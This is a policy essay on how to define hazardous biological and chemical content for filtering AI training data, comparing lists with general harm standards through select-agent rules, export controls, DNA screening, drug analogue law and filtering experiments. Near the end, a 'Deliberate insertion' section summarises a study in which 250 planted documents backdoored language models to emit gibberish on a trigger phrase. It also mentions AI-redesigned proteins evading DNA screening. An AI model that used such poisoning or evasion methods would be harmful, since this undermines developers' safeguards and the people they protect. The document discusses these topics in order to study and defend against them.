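The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) maintains the US health department's list of select agents. According to CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012), the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 involved 29 countries and killed 774 people. The CDC first proposed listing the virus in July 2009, six years after the outbreak ended. All ten comments it received opposed this, mainly because the commenters expected the burden of registration to drive experts away from the research. Three comments in a later round supported the listing, which took effect in December 2012.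 By then 77 organisations holding the virus were already registered with the select agent programme, but up to 38 others may have held it without being registered.

The same revision added Chapare and Lujo, two newly described viruses that cause haemorrhagic fever. One commenter wanted the CDC to list every haemorrhagic fever virus in the same family, including any not yet discovered. The CDC refused because these viruses differ in how deadly and transmissible they are, and said it would keep deciding "on a taxon-by-taxon basis". A broader entry would have gone out of date more slowly but covered more cases that are harmless.

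The CDC can also act quickly. In October 2005 it listed the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic, soon after its own scientists had reconstructed it (Infection Control Today, *1918 Pandemic Influenza Virus Declared a Select Agent*, 2005). The agency used an interim rule, which takes effect before comments are invited. According to the National Select Agents Registry, the listing applied from the day of the announcement. HHS took the same route in 2016, when it added a close relative of the anthrax bacterium and placed it directly in Tier 1.

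The CDC also took the fastest route on 17 November 2021, when it listed hybrids made by deliberately giving the COVID-19 virus genetic material behind the original SARS virus's ability to cause severe disease. The COVID-19 virus itself was not on the list. In the 2021 rule, officials justified skipping advance notice by saying there was "no current regulatory oversight" of these experiments. They admitted that they could not predict how infectious or harmful the hybrids would be, so the listing did not have to wait for an outbreak. The CDC's final rule followed in March 2023.

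This entry is also less likely than most to go out of date, because it refers to the SARS virus's "virulence factors" without listing them all. It works like a small standard inside the CDC's list, so it already covers any virulence factors that scientists identify later.

### Entries that outlive their reasons

A list can also go out of date by keeping entries that no longer belong on it. The most recent revision of the select agent list took effect on 16 January 2025 and removed five agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Three of them were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock and rarely spread between people.

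Officials had already proposed removing two of these species, but the Agriculture Department's inspection service, APHIS, recorded in 2017 that they had decided not to go ahead. The CDC asked for public comment again in March 2020, and 325 of the 335 comments favoured removing at least one species, according to the 2024 version of the rule in the Federal Register. An advisory committee reviewed the comments in seven meetings in 2020, but the CDC did not publish a formal proposal until January 2024. The review is supposed to happen every two years, but this one took almost five years from the first notice to the change.

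Commenters said the listing had hindered work on vaccines and diagnostic tests and discouraged scientists from entering the field. A developer who had copied the list into a filter would have kept removing papers on these bacteria throughout that period.

Names go out of date as well. The revision changed "Ebola virus" to the genus *Ebolavirus* because taxonomists had reorganised the group. Officials also proposed a new name for the monkeypox virus, then dropped it after the comment period. An old name does little harm in a regulation, since virologists know what it means, but a string match on the old name will miss a paper that uses only the new one. A developer can avoid this by listing every name an organism has had, which is tedious but not difficult.

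### A list that one member can block

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use technologies whose export they will control. They decide by consensus, so a single member can block any addition. Russia has vetoed new dual-use entries since 2022, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, and the members have been unable to agree on controls for quantum technology, advanced chipmaking tools and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

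Governments responded by changing their own lists. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* records that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan expanded their controls between 6 and 8 September 2024. Germany, France, Italy and other EU members also introduced national controls. The EU adopted its own controls in 2025, and British regulations that broadly match them took effect on 16 December that year.

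Analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies describe a collapse of consensus, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026). SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, is less pessimistic. It found that Wassenaar and three similar groups still made small updates to their lists in 2025, and that the new national controls mostly covered items the members had already discussed together. It also notes that adding items often takes a long time even without a Russian veto. Wassenaar's members scheduled their next full meeting for December 2026, according to the chair's statement from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2025).

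A single AI developer, like a single government, can add an entry to its own list without anyone else's consent. Getting consent would become difficult again if rival companies or countries adopted a shared list, an idea that the Singapore Consensus treats as in everyone's interest. If they required unanimous agreement, the list could change only when the most reluctant participant agreed.

### Mirror life

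Many of the molecules that organisms are made of could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but nature consistently uses only one. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. It does not exist, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror reagents or products be added to the Australia Group* (2025) described the ability to create it as at least a decade away.

In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) summarises the warning as one of existential risk to humanity. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

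Most official lists of dangerous organisms long predate the warning about mirror organisms, and they name natural pathogens and their modified versions. No government is known to have added mirror organisms by late 2026. RAND has asked forecasters whether mirror products will appear by the end of 2032 on the lists of the United States, Britain, Canada or the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological weapons. For the medium term, Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, followed by regulation of the key technologies after more discussion.

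US research policy might cover mirror bacteria. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* discusses the 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the policy that replaced it in July 2026 relies more on the possible consequences of research than on a list of pathogens. Officials could apply such a policy to mirror bacteria without amending it if they decided that the work fitted its definition of dangerous research.

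Before the warning, however, a harm standard would have done little. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who issued the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks. If a specialist needed a detailed study to see the danger, a contractor labelling papers for a training filter in 2023 would almost certainly have marked the same research as harmless.

### The plan to judge DNA sequences by function

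Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences. The US government issued voluntary guidance on this in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and a presidential order on AI then made screening a condition of federal funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House science office set out the details in a framework in April 2024. Scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy only from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

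At first the framework mainly covered sequences from organisms and toxins that the government already regulated. Officials planned to widen its definition on 13 October 2026 to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they came from. Suppliers would then have had to consider a sequence's function as well as its origin.

Even this functional definition would have needed a list. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that suppliers and makers of DNA-printing machines were to use databases of such sequences, where available, updated regularly as scientists identified more. The definition would in principle have covered a harmful sequence from an unlisted organism, but a supplier would probably have missed it until somebody worked out what it did and added it to a database.

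The change did not happen as planned. The executive order of May 2025 told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with the stated aim of making screening more comprehensive and easier to verify. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. The wider definition in the old framework had been due three weeks before that.

A new U.S. policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-printing machines from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders for potentially dangerous sequences. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy does not cover privately funded scientists, and in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI urges Congress to include them.

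The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will be largely responsible for keeping the policy current. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but warns that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends building on NIST's benchmarks, which test what screening systems can detect, and treats keeping the rules adaptable as one of the main challenges. A functional definition also needs maintenance, because somebody still has to keep finding out what sequences do.

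### How classifiers and benchmarks age

The wording of a harm standard can stay the same for decades, but a developer usually applies it through a classifier, which learns nothing after its training ends. If its training examples date from 2023, the harmful ones probably don't include any about mirror bacteria. The classifier might still flag a paper on the subject because it resembles other dangerous biology, or pass it because the familiar warning signs are missing, and you couldn't predict which by reading the standard.

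Software for screening DNA orders has a similar problem. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four tools that their makers had recently patched to cope with AI-designed proteins. Horvitz found all four effective, though two needed further upgrades first, and still considered it urgent to develop other approaches.

This invented example compares how a classifier and a list might go out of date. Suppose the classifier catches 95 per cent of hazardous documents on subjects covered by its training examples and 40 per cent of those on newer subjects. The list catches 60 per cent of documents on the older subjects and none on the newer ones. In the first year, newer subjects make up 2 per cent of hazardous documents. Three years later, they make up 20 per cent.

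| | First year | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 94% caught | 84% caught |
| List | 59% caught | 48% caught |

The classifier's catch rate falls by about 10 percentage points and the list's by about 11. This result depends heavily on the figure of 40 per cent for the classifier's catch rate on new subjects. A classifier that had learned something general about harm would catch more than that. One that had learned only the vocabulary of its examples might catch almost nothing on new subjects, and would then decline faster than the list because it started with a higher catch rate.

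An outdated classifier is also harder to notice than an outdated list. Anyone who reads a list can see that an entry is missing, but a classifier scores every document, including those unlike anything in its training data. Prompting a new large model with the standard would help, because the model was trained on more recent text, but this takes too much computation to do for a whole corpus.

Benchmarks also go out of date. The WMDP-Bio test, for instance, came out in 2024 with a fixed set of questions. A filtered model could know a good deal about a hazard that scientists recognised later and still score no better than guessing, so the developer would get the same reassuring result every year.

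The errors can also reinforce each other when developers build a classifier's test documents from such a benchmark, as Chen and colleagues did. If the benchmark omits a subject, the test will not reveal whether the classifier misses it too. The developer therefore has to update both the benchmark and the classifier, preferably with help from people who did not write the original examples.

### Which delays a general standard would cure

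Nobody restricted early research on mirror bacteria because people didn't know it was dangerous. A general standard can't prevent this, because whoever applies it has to recognise the harm. But once there is a warning, people applying a standard can act on it immediately, without waiting for a list to be amended.

Slow procedure explains much of the delay over *Brucella* and probably some of the delay over SARS. A standard has an advantage here, because officials can apply it to a new virus, or stop applying it to one that has turned out to be less dangerous, without rewriting it. But the entries of 2005 and 2021 show that a list can change within days when officials want it to. A company has even less reason to delay, because it doesn't have to publish a proposal, collect comments and wait. The slowness of government lists is therefore weak evidence that a developer's list would be slow.

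Those procedures have some value. In the revision that took effect in 2025, officials planned to remove the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1, but kept them there after receiving comments. A developer who changes a list in an afternoon has no time for that kind of review.

Political delays are harder to avoid. A standard already in force helps, because an opponent who could veto a new list entry can't veto each application of the standard. The Chemical Weapons Convention covered the Salisbury agents this way before its members had listed them. But politics can delay adopting a standard as easily as updating a list, and the functional definition for DNA screening was overtaken before it took effect. Inside a company, someone who opposes a new entry because it would remove useful papers could just as easily argue that the papers don't meet the harm standard.

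### Before and after a training run

Unlike the lists that govern laboratories and exports, a definition used to filter training data has to be right only when the developer filters the corpus. A laboratory list has to be right every day, because somebody might acquire a dangerous organism at any time. If a filter's list has been out of date for three years but specialists correct it the week before filtering, the delay does no harm to the next model.

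Developers can therefore revise the definition each time they train a new model, but they may not do so. For its open-weight models of August 2025, OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, which it had released in May 2024, before the warning about mirror bacteria. If OpenAI did not update the filters in between, they did not reflect the warning, whether they used keywords or a classifier.

Revising the definition does not change a model that has already been trained. A company that serves the model online can still block requests about a new hazard, but copies of an open-weight model may stay in use for years with whatever the model learned about that hazard.

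Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason than others to define hazards broadly. They might name whole families of viruses, much as the commenter on Chapare and Lujo suggested, so that the filter also removes papers on relatives whose danger nobody has yet recognised. But the filter would then also remove papers on many relatives that never turn out to be dangerous.

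## How lists and standards are evaded

A broad definition should also be harder to evade than a narrow one, because less falls outside it. Decades of drug law provide a test of this. Legislators have banned drugs by name, by chemical class and by general description, and drug makers and sellers have had strong reasons to look for whatever each ban left out.

### Banning drugs by name

When a government bans a drug by name, manufacturers can switch to a similar one that the law doesn't mention. Drug agencies call these substitutes new psychoactive substances. In 2025, the EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), detected 50 that had not been seen in Europe before and was monitoring 1,050 in total. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, UNODC (2026), had counted 1,525 worldwide by August 2026, up from 1,396 the previous October. That total includes drugs that have since disappeared, and the average one lasts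 less than two years in a national market.

Bans by name are slow by comparison. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can list a drug temporarily under an emergency procedure, but this typically took more than a year for a new chemical relative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). By then, a drug that stays on the market for less than two years may be more than halfway through that time.

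Listing a drug by name can still be effective against that drug. Governments placed the opioid brorphine under international control in 2022, and the number of countries reporting it fell from four in 2021 to one in 2023, according to UNODC's *Emerging analogues of brorphine* (2025). But countries began reporting several of its close analogues in 2024.

### Banning a whole class

In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a class of "fentanyl-related substances", defined by five kinds of change to fentanyl's chemical structure. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows the effects of many of them. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances in the class, but the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the ban also covers unlisted substances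 that fit the definition. Bloomfield and colleagues left open whether unnamed types of pathogen data would be covered in the same way.

After the DEA banned fentanyl analogues (chemical relatives of the drug) as a class, US forensic laboratories' reports of analogues that the law did not name fell from 7,058 in 2016–17 to 787 in 2018–19. The second figure leaves out 11 analogues that the DEA had banned by name shortly before the class ban, so the two figures do not cover the same drugs.

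| Laboratory reports | 2016–17 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Analogues not banned by name | 7,058 | 787 |
| The 11 analogues named just before the class ban | Mostly in the row above | 5,065 |
| All fentanyl analogues and related compounds | 28,464 | 43,967 |

Adding the 11 back gives 5,852 reports for 2018–19, a fall of about 17 per cent instead of 89 per cent. Reports of all analogues and related compounds rose by more than half. The class ban clearly did not end the trade, but it may have discouraged people from inventing new analogues. The DEA identified 26 new ones in the 25 months before the ban and 12 in the 30 months after it. GAO did not try to establish the cause, and China, a major source of these drugs, introduced its own class ban in May 2019.

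Prosecutors had used the American class ban in only eight cases by the end of 2020, so if it deterred anyone, it did so with very little enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* suggests that Congress could require agencies to record such cases separately, which would make the ban's effect on trafficking easier to judge.

A ban on one class of drugs also does not cover other classes. China banned 46 substances by name in July 2024, and within a year officials had found people abusing new substitutes, according to *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances* (Wang, 2025). The government therefore banned all nitazenes, a class of strong opioids, on 1 July 2025. UNODC had recorded 30 nitazenes by then. UNODC's *The emerging threat of cychlorphine* (2026) reports that detections of a different class, the orphines, then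 increased. EUDA's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026) describes the Chinese ban as a likely reason for the increase in Europe. Colombo Plan's *Emergence of orphine class of synthetic opioids* traces the pattern back to 2019, when China banned the fentanyl class and nitazenes followed.

Several orphines appeared in 2024, before China banned the nitazenes, so the ban may have helped the orphines spread but can't explain why people first made them.

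Legislators could avoid banning one class of drugs after another by defining drugs according to their effects in the body. A 2019 US bill would have banned opioids based on the receptor they act on. But morphine acts on the same receptor, so such a law needs exceptions for medicines.

### "Substantially similar" in the US courts

The United States has had a more general standard since 1986. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a listed one if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on the two strictest schedules. They generally also have to show that the seller meant people to consume it, and either that its effect is similar or stronger or that the seller claimed or intended this.

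Defendants have repeatedly argued that the Analogue Act's phrase "substantially similar" is too vague to give fair warning. One trial judge agreed, in a case about a chemical that differed from a listed drug by two atoms and turned into that drug in the body. The appeals court found the similarity clear enough, according to FindLaw's *United States v. Roberts*. In 2020 the same court held that the Act is not vague on its face, in a case against two men who had sold synthetic marijuana containing no listed chemical, according to the opinion on Justia. The men had relied on Supreme Court decisions that struck down other laws. Midpage's *United States v. Requena* explains that those laws made courts imagine an ordinary case of a crime, whereas a jury applying the Analogue Act considers an actual substance.

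In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what a seller must know to be convicted under the Act. Stephen McFadden had supplied "bath salts", drugs with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Virginia, often with labels that borrowed wording from the Act. A jury convicted him on nine counts. The Court held that the jury's instructions were incomplete because the government had to prove that he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. According to the opinion on FindLaw, prosecutors can show either that the seller knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know the law. The Court added that requiring knowledge eases concerns about vagueness. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instructions had made any difference.

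Chief Justice Roberts, who agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, asked readers which of two drugs is a controlled substance. Both are used as cough suppressants and as recreational drugs. The answer is on a public list, but many people would have to look it up.

Courts have upheld the standard, but prosecutors find it hard to use. The Justice Department describes analogue cases as fact-intensive and burdensome, according to Congressional Research Service (2024). Each side brings chemists, and juries have to choose between them. Officials told GAO about one substance that counted as an analogue in two cases but not in a third. Some prosecutors avoid the Act if they can charge a listed drug instead, and at least 143 of the 194 fentanyl analogue cases reported in the 2019 fiscal year involved another drug from the strictest schedule.

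Defence lawyers blame the phrase "substantially similar" in the US law on drug analogues. In its brief for *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers complains that appeals courts use markedly different tests of similarity and that scientists have not agreed on one. Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) go further in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, arguing that the phrase has no scientific meaning.

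Some of these difficulties would be smaller for a training filter. Authors don't go to prison when a developer removes their documents, so they have a much weaker claim to fair warning. A classifier can also score each document without a new dispute between experts, although they might still disagree with the score. But prosecutors who avoid the Act are neglecting a standard in favour of a list, much as Perry Robinson warned that governments were doing with chemical weapons.

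### Britain's ban by effect

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act took effect on 26 May 2016. It bans producing or supplying, for human consumption, any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. The Act therefore lists the psychoactive substances people may sell and bans the rest. An older law with heavier penalties still bans many drugs by name or class.

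The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales of new psychoactive substances had largely ended. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs and 31 shops that had closed. Among people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales, the share who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7 per cent (about 244,000 people) before the Act to 0.4 per cent (about 143,000) after it. Nearly all of the fall was among people who also used other illegal drugs. The Home Office took this as a sign that higher prices and scarcer supplies had done more to reduce use than respect for the new law.

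Street dealers took over much of the trade. Use did not fall significantly among children under 16, and it continued or increased in prisons. Eight new substances were identified in Britain in 2016/17, the same number as the year before, although these figures come from small samples. But a Welsh testing project found 73 new psychoactive substances in the year after the Act, down from 128 in the year before.

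The Home Office suggested two reasons why manufacturers still invent new drugs to avoid a list when a general ban already covers them: the older law is still worth avoiding because its penalties are heavier, and manufacturers sell to many countries with different laws. The yearly number of new substances in Europe fell from 101 in 2014 to 51 in 2017, but it was still 50 in 2025.

British courts applied the definition without much difficulty, ruling that it covered nitrous oxide and several synthetic cannabinoids despite arguments that they were exempt or had not been shown to be psychoactive. Enforcement took more work, because a forensic laboratory has to match a suspected drug to a reference sample, and the police have to commission tests of the compound's effects if nobody has tested it before. The police therefore still depend on a catalogue of known substances. DNA suppliers would have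 depended on a similar catalogue under the functional definition planned for 2026. In England and Wales there were 215 prosecutions under the Act in 2017, compared with about 42,000 under the older drug law.

The Home Office concluded in its review that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), a response from a drug reform campaign group, called the review an admission of extensive failure, since the trade had moved to dealers and new drugs were still arriving. Both readings have some support. The Act was meant to end both open sales and the invention of new drugs, and it succeeded much better at the first. The review had no comparison group because the ban covered the whole country at once.

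### Evading software

Social media users adapt to filters in much the same way. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some of their tags, users switched to altered spellings, which became more elaborate over time. The communities that used these spellings were more active than before, and their posts contained more references to self-harm.

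Some people who evade filters have nothing harmful to hide. In *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used substitute words, such as "unalive" for "kill". Many expected the platform's software to ignore context and remove legitimate videos, including ones by and for minorities. A crude keyword list can thus lead even harmless users to avoid its terms, which makes the list less useful for finding harmful posts.

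Biology has a similar problem. In 2025, Microsoft scientists and colleagues reported that proteins redesigned by AI could escape DNA screening built on known sequences. Horvitz later tested patched screening tools, and two of them exceeded the US screening framework's standard even without further upgrades.

### Why most web authors are not evading anything

Drug makers, social media users and people testing DNA screening know there is a restriction to get past, and they can usually find out whether they succeeded. A drug seller learns which drugs are on the schedule, and a social media user sees a post disappear. People who write web pages get no such feedback from a training filter. Most don't know the filter exists, and many wrote their pages long before it did.

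This makes drug law a poor guide to how quickly a filter's list would fail. Manufacturers have a reason to replace a drug once a government names it, but biologists don't rename an organism because a developer has added it to a list. The entry will keep catching papers until ordinary changes in scientific vocabulary make it obsolete. Because few authors are trying to evade the list, the risk that publishing it would help them do so is a weaker reason to keep it secret. Secrecy might still be sensible if the list pointed readers to an obscure hazard.

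Social media is a partial exception. Someone who uses a substitute word to get past a platform's moderation may also unintentionally get past a developer's keyword filter if the post later ends up in a web crawl. This probably matters more for filtering material about self-harm or drugs than for filtering technical papers, whose authors want other specialists to find them.

### Accidental misses

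A filter can miss a lot of hazardous content even when nobody is trying to evade it. An English keyword list won't match most of the terms in a Portuguese paper. An author may use a synonym that the list omits. Some of the information may be in a diagram or photograph, which a text filter doesn't process. Scanning software may misread a few letters of a term, so that an exact match fails even though a language model could work out the word. A very bad scan is less worrying because a model would learn little from it.

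A harm standard avoids some of these problems in principle, because a document's contribution to harm doesn't depend on its language, but a classifier trained only on clean English examples may also do badly on Portuguese papers and poor scans. Developers can reduce these gaps by translating the list, adding synonyms or giving the classifier more varied examples. Unlike a ban on a drug, these repairs don't prompt anyone to look for another gap.

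Accidental misses matter more when the same hazardous information appears in several documents. If ten documents contain it and a filter has an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Real errors are not independent. The filter will probably catch all or none of ten exact copies, but it has more chances to miss one if they are translations or paraphrases. One surviving copy may also teach a model much less than ten would.

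No developer is known to have published how many hazardous scientific documents its filter missed because of language, synonyms, images or bad scans. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on tidy, generated documents, which would be unlikely to reveal such misses.

The clearest measurement of what filtering misses concerns a different kind of harm, sexual images of children. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, Stanford Internet Observatory, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion captioned image links. Its makers had tried to detect such images before releasing it, but Thiel still found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. These figures are a minimum, because many links had stopped working and the main method could recognise only images already in databases of known abuse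 material. There is no comparable database of hazardous science for checking a text corpus.

Without one, specialists would have to read a very large sample of what the filter kept. In the invented example at the start, the filter kept about 989,000 documents, including 50 hazardous ones it missed, so a specialist would have to read nearly 20,000 documents, on average, to find one miss. Reading only documents on related subjects would be faster but could overlook the misses that nobody expected.

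### Deliberate insertion

Some people plant documents on the web hoping that developers will train on them, a practice researchers call data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This worked for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones had trained on far more ordinary text.

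The experiment taught the models one simple habit, which is much easier than teaching them a body of technical knowledge. Few people would have a reason to plant such knowledge in training data, because anyone who has a hazardous document can already use it or give it directly to a finished model. The exception would be someone who wanted to make a widely used open-weight model more dangerous in other people's hands. A published keyword list would be a weaker defence against such a person than a classifier whose details the developer kept private.

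The comparison with drug law would be closer if a government made filtering compulsory, because developers would then be subject to the definition. A developer that wanted to keep useful biology papers would know exactly which rule prevented it. Under a list, it could keep anything the entries didn't strictly cover. Under a harm standard, it could train a lenient classifier and argue that the remaining papers were harmless, much as defendants under the Analogue Act argue that their drugs are not similar enough to controlled substances.

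## What filtering experiments show

Drug law provides only indirect evidence of how well a definition would work on a training corpus, but a few research groups have tested filters directly. They trained models with and without the material a filter removes, then compared what the models learned. Training from scratch is expensive, so these models are much smaller than the leading ones.

### How well a classifier recognises harmful text

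Before filtering anything, Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising text about CBRN weapons. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A classifier with perfect recall but 10 per cent precision has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

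On generated documents, a large model prompted with the constitution did best, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples, came second with 0.94. The other methods included a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, and a method that flagged a document if a model specialised in harmful text could predict it much better than an ordinary model.

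Chen and colleagues did not give an F1 score for the string match on named entities, because they had designed that list to catch only some kinds of harm. This test therefore does not compare the list with the constitution.

### Adding a list to a classifier

They then trained models on filtered data. One filter used the small classifier alone, another also flagged documents that matched the entity list, and a third added the prompted model as a second step. For each filter, they varied the threshold and compared the effect on hazardous questions with the effect on ordinary chemistry and biology.

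Adding the entity list brought no consistent gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier already caught much of the harmful text containing the listed names. This is plausible, since the same team chose both the names and the classifier's examples with the same weapons in mind. A list might help more if it covered subjects missing from those examples.

Adding the prompted model made the results worse. Models trained with this filter, which had the best F1, scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filter. The increase may be noise, but the filter clearly did not help. The two possible explanations, discussed earlier, are that the test documents were unrealistic and that harm is difficult to specify in a simple prompt.

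The researchers chose the small classifier alone. At their preferred threshold, filtering cut the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. They call this a 33 per cent reduction because it removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model had beaten chance. The margin of error was about 0.4 points on each score, so the drop is probably real. But the unfiltered model did only a little better than chance, and the filtered model kept about two thirds of that advantage.

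The filter caused no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filtering thresholds and falling at others. Chen and colleagues trained both models on the same number of documents, so any lower scores from the filtered model were not due to less training data.

### A blocklist with and without a classifier

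O'Brien and colleagues tested a list on its own. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 410 million web documents, then ran a shorter final phase with more scientific papers and practice at following instructions.

The researchers built their blocklist from 15,231 papers that experts had selected as containing proxy knowledge. A language model extracted scientific terms from each paper, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

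A random sample of the list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The list summarizes a set of examples, much as a simple classifier does, but people can still read it.

The stricter filter, which used only the blocklist, removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 per cent in the final phase. The milder filter added the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96 per cent of documents there. The classifier therefore kept almost half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged in that phase, even though the researchers had set its threshold very low, at about 0.01.

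Even the most thorough version, with a classifier in both phases, added only 0.83 per cent to the computing needed for training. About half of that went on generating synthetic training data for the classifier. Running the classifier on the flagged documents from the main phase took about 0.22 per cent. If those documents were of average length, running it on every document would have taken roughly 2.6 per cent. A list saves computing, but a developer could probably spare the extra computing needed to work without one.

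A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer, for example, would score 46 per cent. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second test in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on both tests.

| Main phase | Final phase | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, answers rated separately | General knowledge |
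|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List, then classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List, then classifier | List, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List, then classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters lowered the second score to about the level of guessing, but the multiple-choice score stayed roughly ten points above that level. Averaged over the two tests, the filters differ by only about one point. Each row describes a single trained model, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

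The milder filter appears to preserve more general knowledge than the list alone, with a score of 57.9 per cent against 55.5. Most of that gap comes from one test, in which the model has to guess the last word of a passage. The two filters also differed in what replaced the removed documents. For the milder filter, the researchers used flagged documents that the classifier had approved, so that the model would still train on plenty of science. The better score may therefore be partly due to these replacements as well as to the classifier's filtering.

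Another reason for caution about all the filtered scores is that the blocklist's terms came from a collection that includes papers used to write the test's questions. The list was therefore unusually well suited to removing what the test measures. A list written without that collection might lower the scores less.

### Why most removed documents may be harmless

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the blocklist on labelled documents, including some from the web, and found a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. (These figures are for the blocklist, although Shilov and colleagues cite them as a classifier's.) More than a third of the test documents contained proxy knowledge. The share in a web crawl is presumably far lower, which would make the blocklist's precision lower too.

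Suppose that 40,000 of 400 million documents, or one in 10,000, are hazardous, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would remove 39,600 hazardous documents and almost four million harmless ones, so only about 1 per cent of the documents it removed would be hazardous.

Suppose a list screens the documents first and passes 91.58 per cent of them without further checks, as the blocklist did in the main phase. If the list misses no hazardous documents, the classifier checks all 40,000 of them but far fewer harmless ones.

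| | Classifier alone | List first, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the classifier scores | 400,000,000 | 33,680,000 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| Harmless documents removed | 3,999,600 | 336,400 |
| Hazardous share of what is removed | 1.0% | 10.5% |

The list makes the filter about ten times as precise, but nearly nine in ten of the documents removed are still harmless. F1 scores from a laboratory test can mislead because they depend on the share of test documents that are harmful. This classifier would have an F1 of 0.99 if half the test documents were harmful, but its F1 is about 0.02 when it is used alone on the corpus.

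The improvement from 1 to 10.5 per cent depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the list misses nothing. The real blocklist missed about 2 per cent even on documents much like those it came from, which would be 800 hazardous documents here. It would probably miss more in documents with unfamiliar wording or in other languages.

A list can be written to catch every known example. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of text about AI systems turning against people, describes a handmade blocklist meant to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10 per cent of the training data. But if people adjust a list until it catches a particular set of examples, perfect recall on that set is weak evidence of how well the list will work on documents they haven't seen.

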